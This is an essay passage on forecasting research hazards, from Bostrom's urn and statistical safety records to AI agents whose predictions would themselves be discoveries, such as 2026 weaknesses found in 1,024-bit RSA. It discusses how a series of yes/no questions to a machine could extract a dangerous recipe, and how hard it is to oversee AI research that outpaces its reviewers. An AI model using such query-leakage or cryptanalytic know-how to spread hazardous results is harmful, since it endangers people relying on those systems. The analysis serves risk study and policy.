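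The total risk of an open-ended field is even harder to judge, because the field includes programmes that nobody has proposed. Bostrom's urn, which Deutsch rejected, represents this total. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a grey ball as one with mixed effects.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with cheap and common materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but physicists could not have known that before they did the physics. He claims only that nobody can reasonably be confident that the urn contains no black ball. He includes "by default" because he thinks much stronger policing and global government might let a civilisation survive a technology that would otherwise ruin it, so whether a ball is black depends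 partly on institutions.

People often reply that humanity has drawn a great many balls without destroying itself, so the rest are probably safe too. Suppose researchers have explored 1,000 directions and none has led to a catastrophe. If every direction carried the same independent risk p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^1000. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, by finding the value of p that would give the record only a 5 per cent chance:

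(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

The solution is a risk of about 0.3 per cent per direction. At that risk, another 10,000 directions would cause 30 catastrophes on average. If a single catastrophe would end research, it would come after about 330 directions on average.

| Harmless directions so far | Upper limit on the risk of each | Average number of catastrophes in 10,000 more, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
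| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

Researchers would need a clean record about three thousand times as long to lower the limit to a level most people would accept.

A Bayesian would point out that the upper limit is not the most likely value, but the Bayesian's own answer depends heavily on prior beliefs. Someone who began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely should now give a probability of 91 per cent to at least one catastrophe in the next 10,000 directions. Someone who began with an even chance that p was exactly zero, and spread the other half evenly, should now give about 0.1 per cent, despite having seen the same record and followed the same rule. A thousand harmless directions rule out large risks, but they hardly help distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of one in 100,000, which adds up to nearly 10 per cent over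 10,000 directions.

These calculations also depend on new directions resembling old ones. But researchers do not choose directions at random. They tend to try what is cheap and familiar first, and each discovery gives them more powerful tools for the next. Most of a field's harmless record may come from a time when nobody in it could have caused a catastrophe. Deutsch's objection that discoveries change what is left in the urn also applies here, and it undermines reassurance from early draws as much as alarm about later ones.

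The assumption is much safer for natural dangers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens* to argue that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. This limit covers even natural dangers nobody has thought of, because the processes behind asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions have changed little over that period. Research has no comparably long and stable history from which to estimate such a limit.

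For the worst catastrophes, the record is also biased because only survivors can look back on it, a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for in the collider argument. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each explore 1,000 research directions, each direction carrying a 0.3 per cent risk of destroying the civilisation. About 50 civilisations survive, and the historians in all 50 find a perfect safety record, as they would if the risk had been zero. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow", because it hides the disasters that would have left no observers.

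Philosophers disagree about how much evidence the shadow removes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a civilisation can treat its survival as a sign that its research was fairly safe. The analogy is persuasive for dangers within living memory, because the people who survived them were already alive and could have died. Whether it applies to older dangers is less clear, because people now alive would never have been born if those had struck. Even if Leslie is right, his argument only restores the 0.3 per cent limit, which was too weak to be reassuring. Smaller disasters leave survivors, so records of laboratory accidents remain good evidence about accidents of that size.

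### When the forecast is the discovery

An AI system might avoid this problem by working out what a research programme would find, but if it succeeded, it would already have done the research. How much work remains depends on the subject. A laboratory still has to make and test the chemist's superconductor, however exactly she has described it, whereas an attack on a cipher is complete once somebody has written it down and checked it.

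On 6 November 2026 Google DeepMind disclosed two weaknesses in an outdated, 1,024-bit form of RSA, a widely used encryption method. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that AI agents found them under human guidance, in a project with academic cryptographers. Keys of 2,048 bits or more, which modern systems almost always use, remain secure, according to Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). The team attacked no real system. Researchers like to work on retired ciphers because they can learn how strong a method is without endangering many people.

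Suppose someone had asked the agents beforehand whether anyone would find a more efficient attack on these keys, and what it would be. They could have answered the first question from past experience. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, wrote that large advances of this sort had usually taken years or decades, so a cautious forecaster might have said "not soon". But a correct and well-grounded answer to the second question would have been the attack itself, so the agents could have given it only by making the discovery they were asked to predict.

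A hazard review of such a subject can therefore produce the hazard. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they found the weaknesses they announced in December during such tests. They then had to treat the findings themselves as dangerous, so they restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. The companies defend the testing by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. This reasoning seems right for weaknesses that already exist in ciphers people use, but it is less convincing for a danger that would not exist until somebody built it, such as a mirror bacterium.

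Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting that a discovery will be made without saying what it will be. Before the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break ciphers in use, though he had no algorithm to describe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, considers talk of "cracked" encryption exaggerated, but the laboratories did have undisclosed results.

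The companies also made an occurrence prediction. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told US officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to the article text that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong. The government asked them to pause this work, though it's unclear whether all of them did. Officials could make this request without having seen an attack, as long as they believed one was within reach.

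### Whose knowledge counts

Popper held that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. If "we" means the public, then an AI system, like the engineer sworn to secrecy, can predict what other people will learn when it already knows it. Popper later used a much wider sense of knowledge. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he held that every figure in a computer-printed book of logarithms is objective knowledge, even if nobody ever reads it. By that standard, a result in an AI system's unread output already counts as knowledge, and the argument applies only to what neither people nor machines have worked out.

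For a government, the narrower sense is more useful. Officials may lack a result that a machine has, and may prefer that nobody publish it. They could ask the machine whether a programme leads to something catastrophic and have it answer only "yes" or "no". The joint statement of 5 December came close to such an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that weaknesses existed, said these were not an immediate threat to the public, and withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Even without those details, the statement gave other organisations a reason to replace vulnerable systems sooner. The two companies moved up the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

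A machine that answers this way can warn of a hazard without revealing how to produce it, which the Stone Age forecaster in MacIntyre's story could not do. But people who hear only "yes" have trouble checking it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and companies tried to calm them. The problem is easier in cryptography, where someone who can break a cipher can prove it by decrypting a message that a sceptic has chosen, without explaining how, but there is no equally harmless way to prove that one could make a dangerous organism.

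A "yes" also reveals information. If a rival thought an approach had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, learning that it works is worth about 10 bits on the scale that Wen, Ma and Liang used to value ideas. Stalin set up a special committee to build an atomic bomb two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima showed that such a bomb worked. AI may make hints of this kind more valuable. Coinlive reports that Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, announced that two young researchers with AI agents had taken a weekend to reproduce about 80 per cent of a quantum code-breaking advance whose details Google had kept secret. This is weak evidence, because it is Kannan's own account and one of the two started by improving an existing design, but it suggests that keeping a method secret may not delay others for long once they know what it achieves.

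A series of answers can reveal far more than a single one. If one of 1,024 possible projects leads to a dangerous result, officials can identify it with ten yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the number of candidates. With enough further questions, they could get the recipe. The machine's operators would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

"No" is a much weaker answer than "yes". A machine can justify "yes" with a single dangerous result, whereas a justified "no" requires it to have considered everything the programme might find. Suppose officials have a credence of 0.02 that a programme contains a catastrophic result, and that the machine would discover such a result 60 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If it answers "no", their credence should become

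(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 0.008

The risk has fallen from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent, which is helpful but not enough for clearance. The 60 per cent figure could only come from tests on dangers that people already recognise. The machine would probably do worse on dangers nobody has thought of, so the officials should be less reassured than the calculation suggests.

A far more capable machine might judge a human-run programme with a success rate close to 100 per cent, because it could find everything before the people did. It cannot do the same for its own research. It does not yet have the knowledge it will discover next year, so Popper's argument applies to it as it once applied to human scientists. Within the limits on self-prediction, the machine can still give credences, or promise not to pursue certain questions and keep the promise. But it cannot base a "no" on the content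 of its future results without working them out first.

A stronger machine could check the weaker one's plans, but someone would then have to judge the stronger machine's research. This difficulty became more pressing in 2026, when AI systems settled dozens of well-known mathematical problems and produced more of the research that needed review. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI could tell the US government what their models had found in cryptography, but not what their next models would find.
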